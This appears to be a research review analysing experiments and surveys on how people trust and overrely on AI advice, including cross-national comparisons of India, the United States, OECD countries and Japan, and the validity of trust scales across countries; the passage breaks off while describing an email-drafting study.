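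Before the problems, students rated their AI literacy, programming literacy and need for cognition. Afterwards they rated their trust in the chatbot, which averaged 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Trust correlated −.42 with appropriate reliance, accounting for about 17% of the variation. The correlations for AI literacy (.03), need for cognition (.04) and programming literacy (−.04) were all near zero. Knowing Python presumably helps people find errors in Python, but these measures are self-ratings, and self-ratings of AI literacy, at least, predict test scores poorly. The .03 correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether knowledge of AI helps.

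Students with low trust rejected wrong recommendations in particular, so blanket scepticism does not explain the correlation with trust. More of the advice was right than wrong, so a student who rejected recommendations at random would have scored below 57.1%. Students with low trust scored well above that.

### Trust and literacy together

Pitts and colleagues also tested whether the link between trust and appropriate reliance depended on AI literacy. Their regression amounts to this formula, in which trust and literacy are standard deviations above or below the average:

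appropriate reliance = 61.9 − 4.62 × trust + 0.92 × literacy − 1.03 × trust × literacy

The starting value of 61.9 follows from the published averages. The last term, the interaction, makes the effect of trust depend on literacy. For a student of average literacy, each additional standard deviation of trust goes with a drop of 4.62 points. The drop is 3.59 points (4.62 − 1.03) if literacy is one standard deviation below average and 5.65 points (4.62 + 1.03) if it is one above.

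| Predicted appropriate reliance | Low trust | Average trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low AI literacy | 64.6% | 61.0% | 57.4% |
| Average AI literacy | 66.5% | 61.9% | 57.3% |
| High AI literacy | 68.5% | 62.8% | 57.2% |

Pitts and colleagues argue that students who know more about AI judge its suggestions more selectively as long as they are cautious, and that this advantage fades as trust grows. But all three figures for high trust are almost exactly 57.1%, the score of someone who accepts everything. Highly trusting students therefore seem to have accepted nearly every recommendation whatever they knew about AI, which left no room for literacy to make a difference. This would explain why scores fall more steeply for the more literate students, who start higher and end at the same level. It would also explain why the decline levelled off at high trust when the researchers fitted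 a curve instead of a straight line.

Even at low trust, the gap between high and low literacy is only four points, or about half a problem out of 14. The interaction also would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. Pitts and colleagues tested four characteristics in this way, so the correction would require a p-value below .0125. The p-value was .014 for AI literacy and .040 for need for cognition.

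### Trust before and after using the AI

Pitts and colleagues think that students who trusted the chatbot checked it less. But the same correlation would appear if students lowered their trust after catching the chatbot's mistakes. Suppose all students start with a trust score of 5.5. Three-quarters of them notice nothing wrong, accept every recommendation and still report 5.5 at the end. The rest work through the code, catch three of the six wrong recommendations and lower their trust to 4. The first group scores 57.1% for appropriate reliance and the second 78.6%, so trust and appropriate reliance have a perfect negative correlation, although everyone brought the same attitude to the task. The overreliance rate in this example is 87.5%, close to the rate in the study.

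Using an AI changes what people think of it. In the picture-sorting experiment by Peters and Scharlau, reported trust fell when the advice got worse. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked for ratings before and after each task. In their first study, 200 Americans from Prolific planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before each one, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information, and could then ask for a plan that ChatGPT had written.

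Participants asked for the AI's plan 81% of the time. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five, and the same increase in self-confidence cut the odds to about a fifth. Participants gave these ratings before they saw the advice for that event, so the advice could not have influenced them. Once people had the plan, confidence hardly affected how closely they copied it. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI raised similarity to the plan by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

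Colombatto and colleagues deleted one important step from each AI plan. People who asked for advice included that step in 15% of their own plans, compared with 30% for people who planned alone. Confidence in the AI made no detectable difference to whether people supplied the missing step, but so few did that the test is weak. An omission is also harder to notice than a false statement.

The second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, this time with three steps missing from each plan. People with advice included 18% of the missing steps and people without it 25%, so the advice made people overlook steps. Again, confidence in the AI did not predict who supplied the missing steps, but self-confidence did. After planning with advice, people were about a quarter of a standard deviation more confident in the AI's information for that event than people who had planned alone.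 The difference did not carry over to a later event that everyone planned without help. A rating given straight after a task therefore partly reflects how that task went. Confidence rose here because the AI's plans had gaps but no obvious errors. Students who caught a chatbot misreading Python would presumably have lost confidence.

### Expecting the AI to be right

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, changed people's expectations by telling some of them how accurate the AI was. They recruited 545 Americans through Prolific to read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. Half of the groups learned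 its accuracy before deciding.

| AI's accuracy | Switch rate, accuracy hidden | Switch rate, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | about 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When participants were not told the AI's accuracy, they switched about equally often regardless of which AI they had. On average, they expected it to be right on about three transcripts out of five. They switched less when they learned it was right on only one or two, but their behavior changed little when they learned it was right on three, as expected. Because the researchers randomly chose who received this information, the drop in switching is good evidence that expectations affect reliance.

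Across individuals, the switch rate was 4.4 points higher for each additional transcript that a person expected the AI to get right. As with trust in the Python study, participants reported these expectations at the end and may have adjusted them to fit what they had done. To check this, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked smaller groups of about 30 for their expectations before the task and paid them for a correct estimate. The average was again about three out of five, so people did bring this expectation with them. But asking first changed how often people switched when the AI was 20% accurate.

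High expectations made people switch to the AI's answer more often but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. The extra switching helped when the AI was good and hurt when it was bad. The expectations were reasonable, since the guesses came from GPT-4, which had identified the right person in 56% of all 132 transcripts. The researchers then chose transcripts so that one version of the AI was right only 20% of the time. People relied too much on that version because they expected accuracy close to what GPT-4 had achieved on the full set.

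The same applies to other experiments with scripted errors. In one, computing students had an overreliance rate of 86% with an AI that made six planted errors in 14 problems. Many of them had probably used chatbots that rarely fail on a few lines of Python, so it was sensible to start out trusting this one. Part of such a rate therefore reflects how much less reliable the experimenters' AI is than the ones participants know.

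Moderate differences in expectations between a panel and the public would not change the results much. If the public expected the AI to be right 50% of the time and panel members expected 60%, the difference would be half a transcript out of five, and the public's switch rate would be about two percentage points lower than the panel's.

### Values attributed to an AI

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested a different kind of belief, that an AI has values. They asked 149 Prolific participants in India and the United States to write two short texts each, on topics such as a favourite food or a request for leave, while GPT-4o offered to complete their sentences. Some participants first saw a bar chart of "the AI's values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international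 opinion survey. The study measured reliance as the share of the final text that the AI had written.

That share was 36.4% for people who saw no chart and 23.8% for people who saw it before writing and answered the values questions only at the end. The statistical test treats each person's two texts as independent. If the two texts were moderately alike in how much the AI wrote (a correlation of .5), the result would just miss the threshold Gao and colleagues set. Two other groups answered the values questions before writing and then saw the chart, and one of them saw their own answers beside the AI's. Neither group relied on the AI significantly less than people who saw no chart.

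Among everyone who saw a chart, people whose answers differed more from the AI's let it do less of the writing, mainly because of differences on social questions. If disagreement were the cause, the effect should have been strongest in the group that saw the two sets of answers side by side. The link could also reflect nationality, because Indian participants relied on the AI far more than Americans did and the regression does not adjust for country. The size of the link is unclear because Gao and colleagues describe the difference in values as running from 0 to 1, but the coefficient's standard error is too small for that scale.

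None of the AI's suggestions in this experiment were right or wrong, so the experiment shows at most that people who see an AI as unlike themselves accept less of its text, whether good or bad.

### Trick questions and a faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, separated right advice from wrong. Participants in their three main experiments answered seven trick questions. The best-known question of this type asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. Participants could consult a chatbot about each question, and did about half the time. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

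| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, university laboratory | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Experiment 3, no payment for right answers | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

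These rates cover only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, so they leave out anyone wary enough to avoid it. In the Python study, where every student saw every recommendation, the gap was 11.6 points.

After answering the questions, participants filled in a three-item scale of trust in AI. In the first experiment, participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. In the second, they had 2.5 times the odds of following an answer, right or wrong. But in the aircraft experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI switched slightly less often when their AI background was held constant.

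Shaw and Nave also gave participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher had about a quarter of the odds of following a wrong answer. In the second, scores had no detectable relationship with how often people followed the chatbot overall. The two results are compatible, because people who reject more wrong answers may also accept more right ones. The second analysis did not separate right answers from wrong ones, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

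The results for need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy mental effort, are less consistent. In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less, but when they did consult it, they followed its wrong answers about as often as others did. A combined analysis of all the experiments compared people who accepted a wrong answer with people who replaced it with the right one. The odds of accepting the wrong answer were about half as high for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, 0.37 times as high for fluid intelligence, and 4.4 times as high for trust.

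The figure for trust is the largest of the three but also the least certain. Participants who caught the chatbot giving a silly answer had reason to report less trust, whereas catching an error is unlikely to raise anyone's score on a reasoning test. In the second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice reported more trust than people who used it once or never (4.44 versus 3.45). They may have consulted it because they trusted it, or they may have come to trust it by using it, as people did when Colombatto and colleagues assigned advice at random.

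In the third experiment, payment and feedback helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. They followed far fewer wrong answers than the unpaid group and slightly more right ones. In the lie-detection experiment, by contrast, people who learned that the AI was poor mainly switched less often. Trick questions are easier to check than a stranger's honesty, which may explain part of the difference. Payment alone might also have been enough, since 64% of the paid group's answers were right on a question without the chatbot, compared with 42% of the unpaid group's.

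## Algorithm aversion and reliance in India, the United States and other OECD countries

The aircraft experiment covered nine countries, but not India. Three studies with Indian participants reached different conclusions. *Is algorithm aversion WEIRD?* (Liu, Kirshner and Lim, 2023) found Indians and Americans equally averse to algorithms. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) *From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) found that Indians and people from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, both followed an AI adviser about as often as a human one. *"Because AI is 100% right and safe"* (Kapania and colleagues, 2022) reported that many Indians give AI a lot of authority.

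| Study | Sample | Task | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | People in India and the United States | Medical and financial scenarios | Aversion to algorithms | No difference between the countries |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 351 people from OECD countries (Prolific), 302 from India (Mechanical Turk) | Simulated drone missions with advice from a human or an AI | How often people followed the advice | No difference between human and AI advice in either sample |
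| Kapania and colleagues | 32 interviews and 459 survey responses in India | Questions about AI | Stated attitudes | Many respondents granted AI high authority |

None of these studies measured how often people accepted wrong advice, so they cannot show whether Indians overrely on AI more than Americans or Europeans do.

### Equal aversion and its possible causes

Liu and colleagues proposed two drivers of algorithm aversion. One is unfamiliarity, since people may avoid algorithms they know little about. The other is uniqueness neglect, the belief that an algorithm ignores what is special about one's case. For example, a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses may expect a program to treat them as an average patient but expect a doctor to notice the difference.

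Indians and Americans can be equally averse to algorithms even if the drivers of aversion differ in strength between the two countries. Suppose each point of uniqueness neglect adds 6 points to a person's aversion and each point of familiarity removes 4. Americans who average 5 on both scales would have an aversion of 30 − 20 = 10. Indians who average 3 on uniqueness neglect and 2 on familiarity would have an aversion of 18 − 8 = 10. Aversion is the same, but telling Indians more about algorithms would reduce it more than telling Americans, who already know them well.

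Belief in uniqueness neglect also has little chance to affect results in most reliance experiments, because participants judge impersonal cases such as hotel reviews, aircraft or photographs of meals. The belief could matter a great deal when people get advice about their own health or savings, so a panel's reliance rate on impersonal tasks may be a poor predictor of its reliance on such advice in any country.

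### Trust in human and AI advisers

Participants in the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues played drone operators who either rescued people or defended against terrorists. They made eight decisions, four with a human adviser and four with an AI, and had 30 seconds for each. Some chose for themselves after hearing the advice, while others watched the adviser decide and could intervene. The researchers changed the characters' names and appearance to suit each sample.

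Afterwards, participants rated how capable and how morally trustworthy each adviser was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The averages below come from the regressions without control variables.

| | India, AI | India, human | OECD, AI | OECD, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser's capability | 5.22 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 5.14 |
| Moral trust | 4.99 | 5.64 | 4.35 | 4.98 |
| Responsibility for the outcome (1–7) | 4.49 | 5.10 | 2.60 | 4.30 |

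Indians considered the human adviser slightly more capable than the AI, whereas OECD participants considered the AI more capable by half a point. Both groups considered the human more morally trustworthy. The paper's text describes moral trust as lower in India, but its regression contradicts this. The groups differed most on responsibility. OECD participants assigned little to the AI, while Indians assigned the AI slightly more than OECD participants assigned the human.

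The samples also differed in more than nationality. The Indian participants were about ten years older on average (35 against 25), 24% of them were women compared with 58% of the OECD sample, and 81% had studied mathematics compared with 36%. They also rated their affinity for technology higher. Adjusting for these characteristics did not change the gaps in trust much. But no adjustment can remove the difference in recruitment, because all the Indian participants came from Mechanical Turk and all the others from Prolific. Tang and colleagues found that American respondents from these two panels differed sharply in what they knew about online security. The OECD sample is also mostly European, with only 23% of answers from North America, so it provides little evidence about Americans in particular.

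### Reliance in the drone missions

In each sample, the rates at which participants departed from human and AI advice differed by one percentage point or less, with a margin of error of about four points. This doesn't match the ratings, which would lead one to expect OECD participants to follow the AI more than the human, and Indian participants to do the reverse.

The two samples also followed advice about equally often overall. The published regressions imply rates of roughly 54% for OECD participants and 53% for Indians, assuming that each sample had as many rescue missions as defence missions. OECD participants followed advice six percentage points less often in rescue missions than in defence missions. Indians followed it slightly more often in rescue missions, but the difference was not significant. (The paper's text gives the opposite direction in one place.) OECD participants also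 followed advice 13 points more often in the fourth round than in the first, while Indians showed no such trend.

A rate of 53% or 54% is close to what people would score if they ignored the advice. Each decision offered three options, including a safer one with the best chance of helping at least somebody and one with the highest expected number of people saved. The advisers recommended each of these two half of the time and never recommended a poor option. Someone who always took the safer option without reading the advice would agree with it 50% of the time. Participants gave no initial answer, so there is no other way to tell whether those who agreed with the advice were following it. The experiment may have found no national difference in reliance because the advice had little influence on anyone.

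The experiment couldn't have measured overreliance because there was no clearly right answer. A cautious operator and one who maximises expected lives saved can disagree without either being wrong. But the experiment shows that a national difference in stated trust need not produce a matching difference in behaviour, at least in a task where people already have a preference between risk and reward.

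### Indians and Americans writing with AI

Two writing experiments found a difference in behaviour. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific. (Agarwal's team is separate from Agrawal's.) Everyone wrote four short texts in English, on a favourite food, a celebrity, a festival and a request for leave. About half of them worked with GPT-4o, which offered to complete their sentences. Gao and colleagues later adapted the procedure for their experiment on an AI's supposed values. Both studies measured reliance as the AI's share of the final text.

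| | India | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 53% | 42% | 11 points |
| Gao and colleagues, people who saw no chart of values | 51% | 22% | 29 points |
| Gao and colleagues, everyone | 44% | 18% | 26 points |

Indians relied on AI more than Americans in both experiments, but the gap was larger in the later one. The Indian figure hardly changed, while the American figure fell by 20 points, almost twice the earlier gap between the countries. Both teams used Prolific, the same model and nearly the same topics. Gao and colleagues asked for two texts instead of four, waited longer before showing suggestions, and advertised the study as a collection of personal stories so that people would not rely entirely on the AI. Any of these changes could have affected Americans more than Indians. A single experiment therefore gives a poor estimate of how much people in either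 country rely on AI, even for one kind of task.

Fluency in English could explain part of the gap. Without suggestions, Indians took an average of 278 seconds per text and Americans 232. With suggestions, they took 180 and 161 seconds. Suggestions therefore saved Indians about 99 seconds and Americans 71, but this difference was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-native speakers found inline suggestions more appealing than native speakers did. If this explanation is right, Swedes or Brazilians writing in English would also tend to rely more on suggestions, and Indians writing in Hindi might not.

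Indians let the model write more than Americans did, even though its suggestions often had little to do with them. Its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Cultural distance from the AI would predict the opposite result, since Gao and colleagues found that people whose values differed more from the AI's let it write less.

Accepting more suggestions is not evidence of overreliance, since a suggested phrase may suit the writer. The closest thing to wrong advice was the suggestion of a food that the writer would not otherwise have chosen. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI named sushi as their favourite food, but sushi appeared in three of the 36 texts that Indians wrote with AI. This may reflect the AI's influence, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

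Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians changed suggestions more often than Americans did, in 63.5% of texts versus 59.4%, and that this difference was highly significant. But their test treated 100 random resamples of each country's data as independent observations, so drawing more resamples would have made the result more significant. The spread across the resamples implies an uncertainty of about six percentage points in the difference. The four-point gap could therefore easily be chance, and it gives little reason to think that Indians corrected the AI more than Americans did.

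### Country can shift the level without changing the effect

The writing experiments also bear on whether an interface affects reliance differently across countries, or whether countries differ only in their level of reliance. Among people who saw the chart of the AI's values before writing and rated their own values afterwards, the AI's share of the text was 36% in India and 11% in the United States. These shares were 15 and 11 points lower, respectively, than among people who saw no chart. The relative drop was larger for Americans (48% against 30%). With about 20 people per country in each group, the samples are too small for either comparison to show that the chart worked better in one country. The chart lowered reliance in both countries, but Indians who saw it still relied on the AI more than Americans who did not.

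*CompanionSim* (2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of chatbots. People in four countries, including India, differed considerably in how human or trustworthy they initially found chatbots, but not significantly in how they reacted when a chatbot behaved like a companion. The study measured ratings rather than reliance, and its test may have been too weak to detect a difference in reactions. Still, both results suggest that researchers can generalize a comparison between two interfaces to another country more safely than a reliance rate.

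### Interviews, scenarios and behaviour

Kapania and colleagues define AI authority as accepting an AI's influence over one's actions without adequate evidence of what the system can do. About 79% of their survey respondents said they would accept AI decisions. Liu and colleagues found that Indians are as averse to algorithms as Americans, but the two studies asked different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

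A person can accept an AI's decision and still prefer a human's. When a study scenario offers both, participants' choices show which they prefer. Interviews about AI in daily life don't offer that choice, and the realistic alternative to AI may be a long wait for a doctor or no doctor at all. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their teachers more than AI but turned to AI more often, because it was always available and they did not have to worry about looking foolish. If access to experts differs between countries, people with the same opinion of AI could use it very differently.

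Interviews also record general beliefs, which may only loosely predict behaviour on a particular trial. Someone who says that AI is nearly always right may still keep their own answer about a drone mission because of a firm view about risk. Conversely, the students who accepted 86% of misleading recommendations about Python code rated their trust in the chatbot at only 5.0 out of 7. Neither kind of evidence can be used to correct the other. Interviews are better for explaining why people put up with a faulty system, while scripted experiments are better for measuring how often they follow its mistakes.

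The samples differ too. Both writing experiments required English, which most Indians don't speak. Agarwal and colleagues had trouble finding even 60 Indians on Prolific, and 85% of those they found had a degree. They warn that these participants may know American culture better than the average Indian because they have worked on international studies. On Mechanical Turk, at least two-thirds of the Indians in the drone experiment had been to university. *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations* (2025), which analysed 238 prompts, likewise drew on English-speaking urban professionals. It suggests that these users treat ChatGPT as a trusted adviser, but cautions that the evidence on differences between countries is too thin for firm conclusions.

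The direction in which this selection biases the results is unclear. According to *WEIRD institutions and consumers perceptions of artificial intelligence in 31 countries*, willingness to trust AI is lower in countries with more education and higher incomes. If this also holds among individuals within India, which is uncertain, the educated Indians on panels would trust AI less than other Indians do, and the experiments would understate the difference between India and the United States.

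### Explaining reliance with individualism scores

Many studies attribute differences of this kind to individualism, the degree to which people put personal goals before those of their group. On the psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey-based scale of individualism, India scores 48 and the United States 91. Agrawal and colleagues use individualism to explain why Indians held programmers, sellers and the AI itself more responsible. They argue that people in collectivist societies spread responsibility over everyone who contributed to an outcome, but they only hypothesize that this extends from people to machines.

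A national score is an average, and the people in an experiment may be far from it. Suppose individualism averaged 45 in India and 55 in the United States, with a standard deviation of 15 among individuals in each country. In about 32% of random pairs of one Indian and one American, the Indian would be the more individualist. Assigning every Indian participant a score of 45 would hide this overlap, and would be even less accurate for Indians on Prolific, who are unusual in education, language and occupation. Agarwal and colleagues did better by measuring participants' own values, and found that Indians and Americans differed on eight of ten. However, they used the answers to confirm that the groups differed and did not test whether any of these values predicted reliance.

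National individualism scores can also fail to predict answers to questions that seem closely related. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked people in five countries about situations in which a personal preference conflicts with a social norm. When the question was about their own choice, 23.9% of answers in India allowed the preference, compared with 22.9% in the United States and 42.1% in Brazil, which has the lowest individualism score of the five. Countries' individualism rankings also depend on which survey researchers use. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) used scores derived from the World Values Survey, in which Japan, often described as collectivist, scored as more individualist than Germany (4.07 against 3.38), and India scored 2.08.

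Individualism is also only one of many differences between India and the United States. A comparison of two countries cannot show which difference explains the results, whether it is income, schooling, mother tongue, access to experts or experience of AI. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) discusses three explanations for why Asians might accept machines more readily than Westerners. Two are cultural and rest on history and religion. For instance, traditions such as Shinto attribute spirits to objects, while Christianity sets humans apart from the rest of nature. The third is exposure, because people who often meet robots may get used to them. The evidence for the pattern is mixed, as some comparisons found Asians more positive about machines and others found them less positive. Exposure matters most for research on panels,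 because a person's experience of AI can change within a year, and a difference that depends on it would not be a stable trait of a country.

### A design that could separate culture from the rest

A better comparison would use a task that has right answers and AI advice that is sometimes wrong, so that researchers could measure both overreliance and underreliance. Participants in each country would first answer without AI, which would show how difficult the task is for them. Without this baseline, a group that knows less about the subject would appear to overrely more. Researchers would recruit participants the same way in every country, ideally by random sampling, and include people who have never used a chatbot.

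Researchers would then need people who differ in nationality but are otherwise alike. They could recruit equal numbers in each country with and without a degree, and with and without regular AI use, and compare Indians with Americans within each of the four groups. If the gap disappeared among regular users with degrees, experience and education would be the more likely cause. If it remained in all four groups, culture, language or income would be more likely. Culture may also influence who starts using AI, in which case holding experience constant would remove part of culture's effect, so researchers should report the gap both with and without adjusting for experience.

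Language is easier to isolate because researchers can randomly assign bilingual Indians to do the task in English or in their first language, with the same advice. If participants followed more wrong advice in English, fluency would account for at least part of what the writing experiments found. Researchers cannot assign individualism, but they can measure it for each person and check whether it predicts reliance within India and within the United States.

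Adding more countries would also help separate individualism from income. Brazil and South Africa, for example, are both middle-income countries, but *Whose Norms?* lists individualism scores of 38 for Brazil and 65 for South Africa. The two countries also differ in many other ways, so a convincing study would need a range of countries or would have to rely on variation between people within each country.

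The samples would have to be much larger than those of the writing experiments. Suppose that individuals' overreliance rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and the true gap between two countries is 5 points. Researchers would need about 390 people per country to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. They would need about 1,570 per country to test whether an interface reduces overreliance by 5 points more in one country than in the other. Gao and colleagues had 73 Indians and 76 Americans, divided among four groups.

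## National attitudes to AI and the use of AI drafts in Japan and the United States

National polls about AI may predict only part of how people use an AI aid. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, offered AI-written emails to employees in Japan and the United States. Americans, who report more worry about AI in national polls, were much less likely to ask for a draft. Yet the Americans who did ask kept slightly more of the AI's text than the Japanese participants did.

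### What people in different countries say about AI

In *WEIRD?*, Howell (2025) compared a 2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries with national statistics. A smaller share of people were willing to trust AI in countries with more education, higher incomes and stronger democratic institutions. Howell suggests that people used to corrupt or inconsistent officials may prefer the precision of an algorithm, and that people in democracies may wait for institutions to assure them that a technology is safe. People in more educated countries were also less likely to say they understood AI. Schooling is unlikely to reduce understanding, so part of the pattern may come from how people in different countries answer such questions.

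*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 30,994 people in 35 countries to an online survey from the summer of 2023. Participants rated four statements, such as "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor". Willingness to hand such roles to AI differed between countries by nearly 30 percentage points, even after adjusting for gender, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information. The analysis did not adjust for experience with AI, so the gap could partly reflect how many people in each country had used a chatbot by then. The survey also covered only internet users, who are less typical of the population in some countries than in others.

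*On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) presented ten decisions, most with serious risks, to nationally representative samples in six countries. In every country, a large majority wanted a human rather than an algorithm to decide. A brief account of the data behind the algorithm reduced that majority by 11 percentage points, while a brief account of the human's expertise increased it by 3. Because a short text changed the answers this much, they are a loose guide to what people would do after months with a particular system.

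People in different countries can also fear the same use of AI for different reasons. Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about six jobs, including doctor, judge and care worker (*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, 2024). Participants rated which traits each job requires, such as warmth or fairness, and how far AI could have them. People feared AI more in jobs where it seemed to lack the required traits. Differences between countries followed the same pattern, so fear of AI doctors in a country depends on what its people expect from doctors as well as on what they think of AI.

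None of these national patterns shows how individuals within a country differ. Suppose that in two countries, graduates score 10 points higher than other people on favourability to AI. In the first, 20% of people are graduates, and graduates score 80 and others 70, for an average of 72. In the second, half are graduates, and graduates score 60 and others 50, for an average of 55. The second country is more educated but less favourable to AI, although graduates are more favourable than others in both. *Conditional Values* (2026), which covers 24 countries, similarly distinguishes national averages from individual relationships. It adds that an average depends on who gives an opinion, and that those who did so in Indonesia and Egypt were a particularly selected group.

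### Whether a trust score means the same in each country

A questionnaire usually measures trust with several statements, and statisticians model the rating that a person gives to each one as

rating = intercept + loading × trust + error

A statement's loading is how much its rating rises with each extra point of trust, and its intercept is the rating when trust is zero. Measurement invariance means that the scale works the same way in every country, and researchers test it in steps. Configural invariance requires the same statements to group together in each country, metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts.

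Suppose that people in two countries have the same average trust of 5 and that the loading is 1 in both. The intercept is 0 in the first country and 1 in the second, because people in the second choose higher numbers more readily. The average ratings will be 5 and 6, even though average trust is the same. But within each country, someone with two more points of trust still gives a rating two points higher. Metric invariance (equal loadings) is therefore enough to compare how strongly trust predicts reliance in the two countries, but comparing their average trust also requires scalar invariance (equal intercepts).

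Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested a four-statement scale of attitudes to AI on 511 people in Poland, 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States.

| Average rating (1–10) | Poland | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
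| AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |
| All four statements | 5.46 | 5.48 | 6.16 |

Poles and Britons had almost the same overall average, but Poles were more hopeful that AI would improve their lives and Britons were more likely to expect to use it, so which country looks more favourable depends on the choice of statements. When Talik and colleagues required equal intercepts across the countries, an index of model fit fell by 0.025, more than the limit of 0.010 they had set. They conclude that researchers should avoid comparing the three countries' attitudes on this scale. Recruitment also differed, since the British and American participants were on Prolific and a polling company recruited the Poles.

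Other scales have had similar problems. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) found equal loadings but unequal intercepts across nine countries when it treated support for military AI as a single attitude. In *GAAIS-J*, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) gave 3,689 people in Japan a translation of a widely used scale of attitudes to AI, and had to drop a statement that was only weakly related to the rest. A Japanese average on that scale therefore covers slightly different statements from an American one. *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) removed two of 11 statements about facial recognition because they worked badly in some of its five countries. Researchers sometimes compare countries despite such results. According to *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), a ranking of 68 countries by trust in scientists used raw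 scores although the scale had failed the test.

*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that measurement invariance is rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology. A scale can fail an invariance test over differences too small to matter. Americans rated all four of the statements above higher than Poles and Britons did, so they would still score higher if any one statement were dropped. But if people in one country habitually rate every statement a point higher, a scale can pass when it shouldn't, because the data look the same as if those people liked AI more.

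Different rating habits could explain why Indian participants in the drone experiment rated the AI as less capable than OECD participants did but followed advice about as often. Comparing ratings of human and AI advisers within one country is safer because the same people rate both on the same statements, so any habit of giving high or low ratings largely cancels out.

### Attitudes and behaviour across 163 studies

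*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies in which 82,078 people compared AI with humans. It measures preference with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need to treat the case individually. Otherwise they preferred the human (d = −0.50). For example, people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and humans for medical diagnosis.

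The meta-analysis found a stronger preference for AI in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour. Opinion polls may therefore overstate people's readiness to use AI, although differences in the studies' tasks and participants could also explain the gap. Aversion to AI was stronger in countries with more education and internet use, which fits Howell's results. Preference for AI was stronger in countries with low unemployment. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people who worry about being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it.

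According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the unemployment, education and internet figures behind these country results are World Bank statistics for the whole country rather than for each study's participants. A study on a panel where half the members have degrees is therefore treated like one on a cross-section of the public.

Studies also varied a lot for reasons that the theory doesn't cover. When the researchers split the tasks at the median ratings of capability and personalisation, the average d in the most favourable category was 0.20. But the true effect in a new study in that category should fall anywhere between −0.26 and 0.66 four times out of five (the 80% prediction interval). Even under conditions that favour AI, a new study could easily find that people prefer a human.

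### Emails to a boss

Sakai and colleagues recruited 99 full-time workers in Japan and 158 in the United States through Prolific. Each wrote three emails to an imaginary boss in their own language, so fluency in English cannot explain the results, though it might in the writing experiments with Indian participants. One email asked for leave at short notice to attend a wedding, another objected to a change in a project's data collection, and the third turned down extra work. Participants wrote their first email without AI. For the other two, they could press a button to get an AI draft, which they could edit, submit unchanged or ignore.

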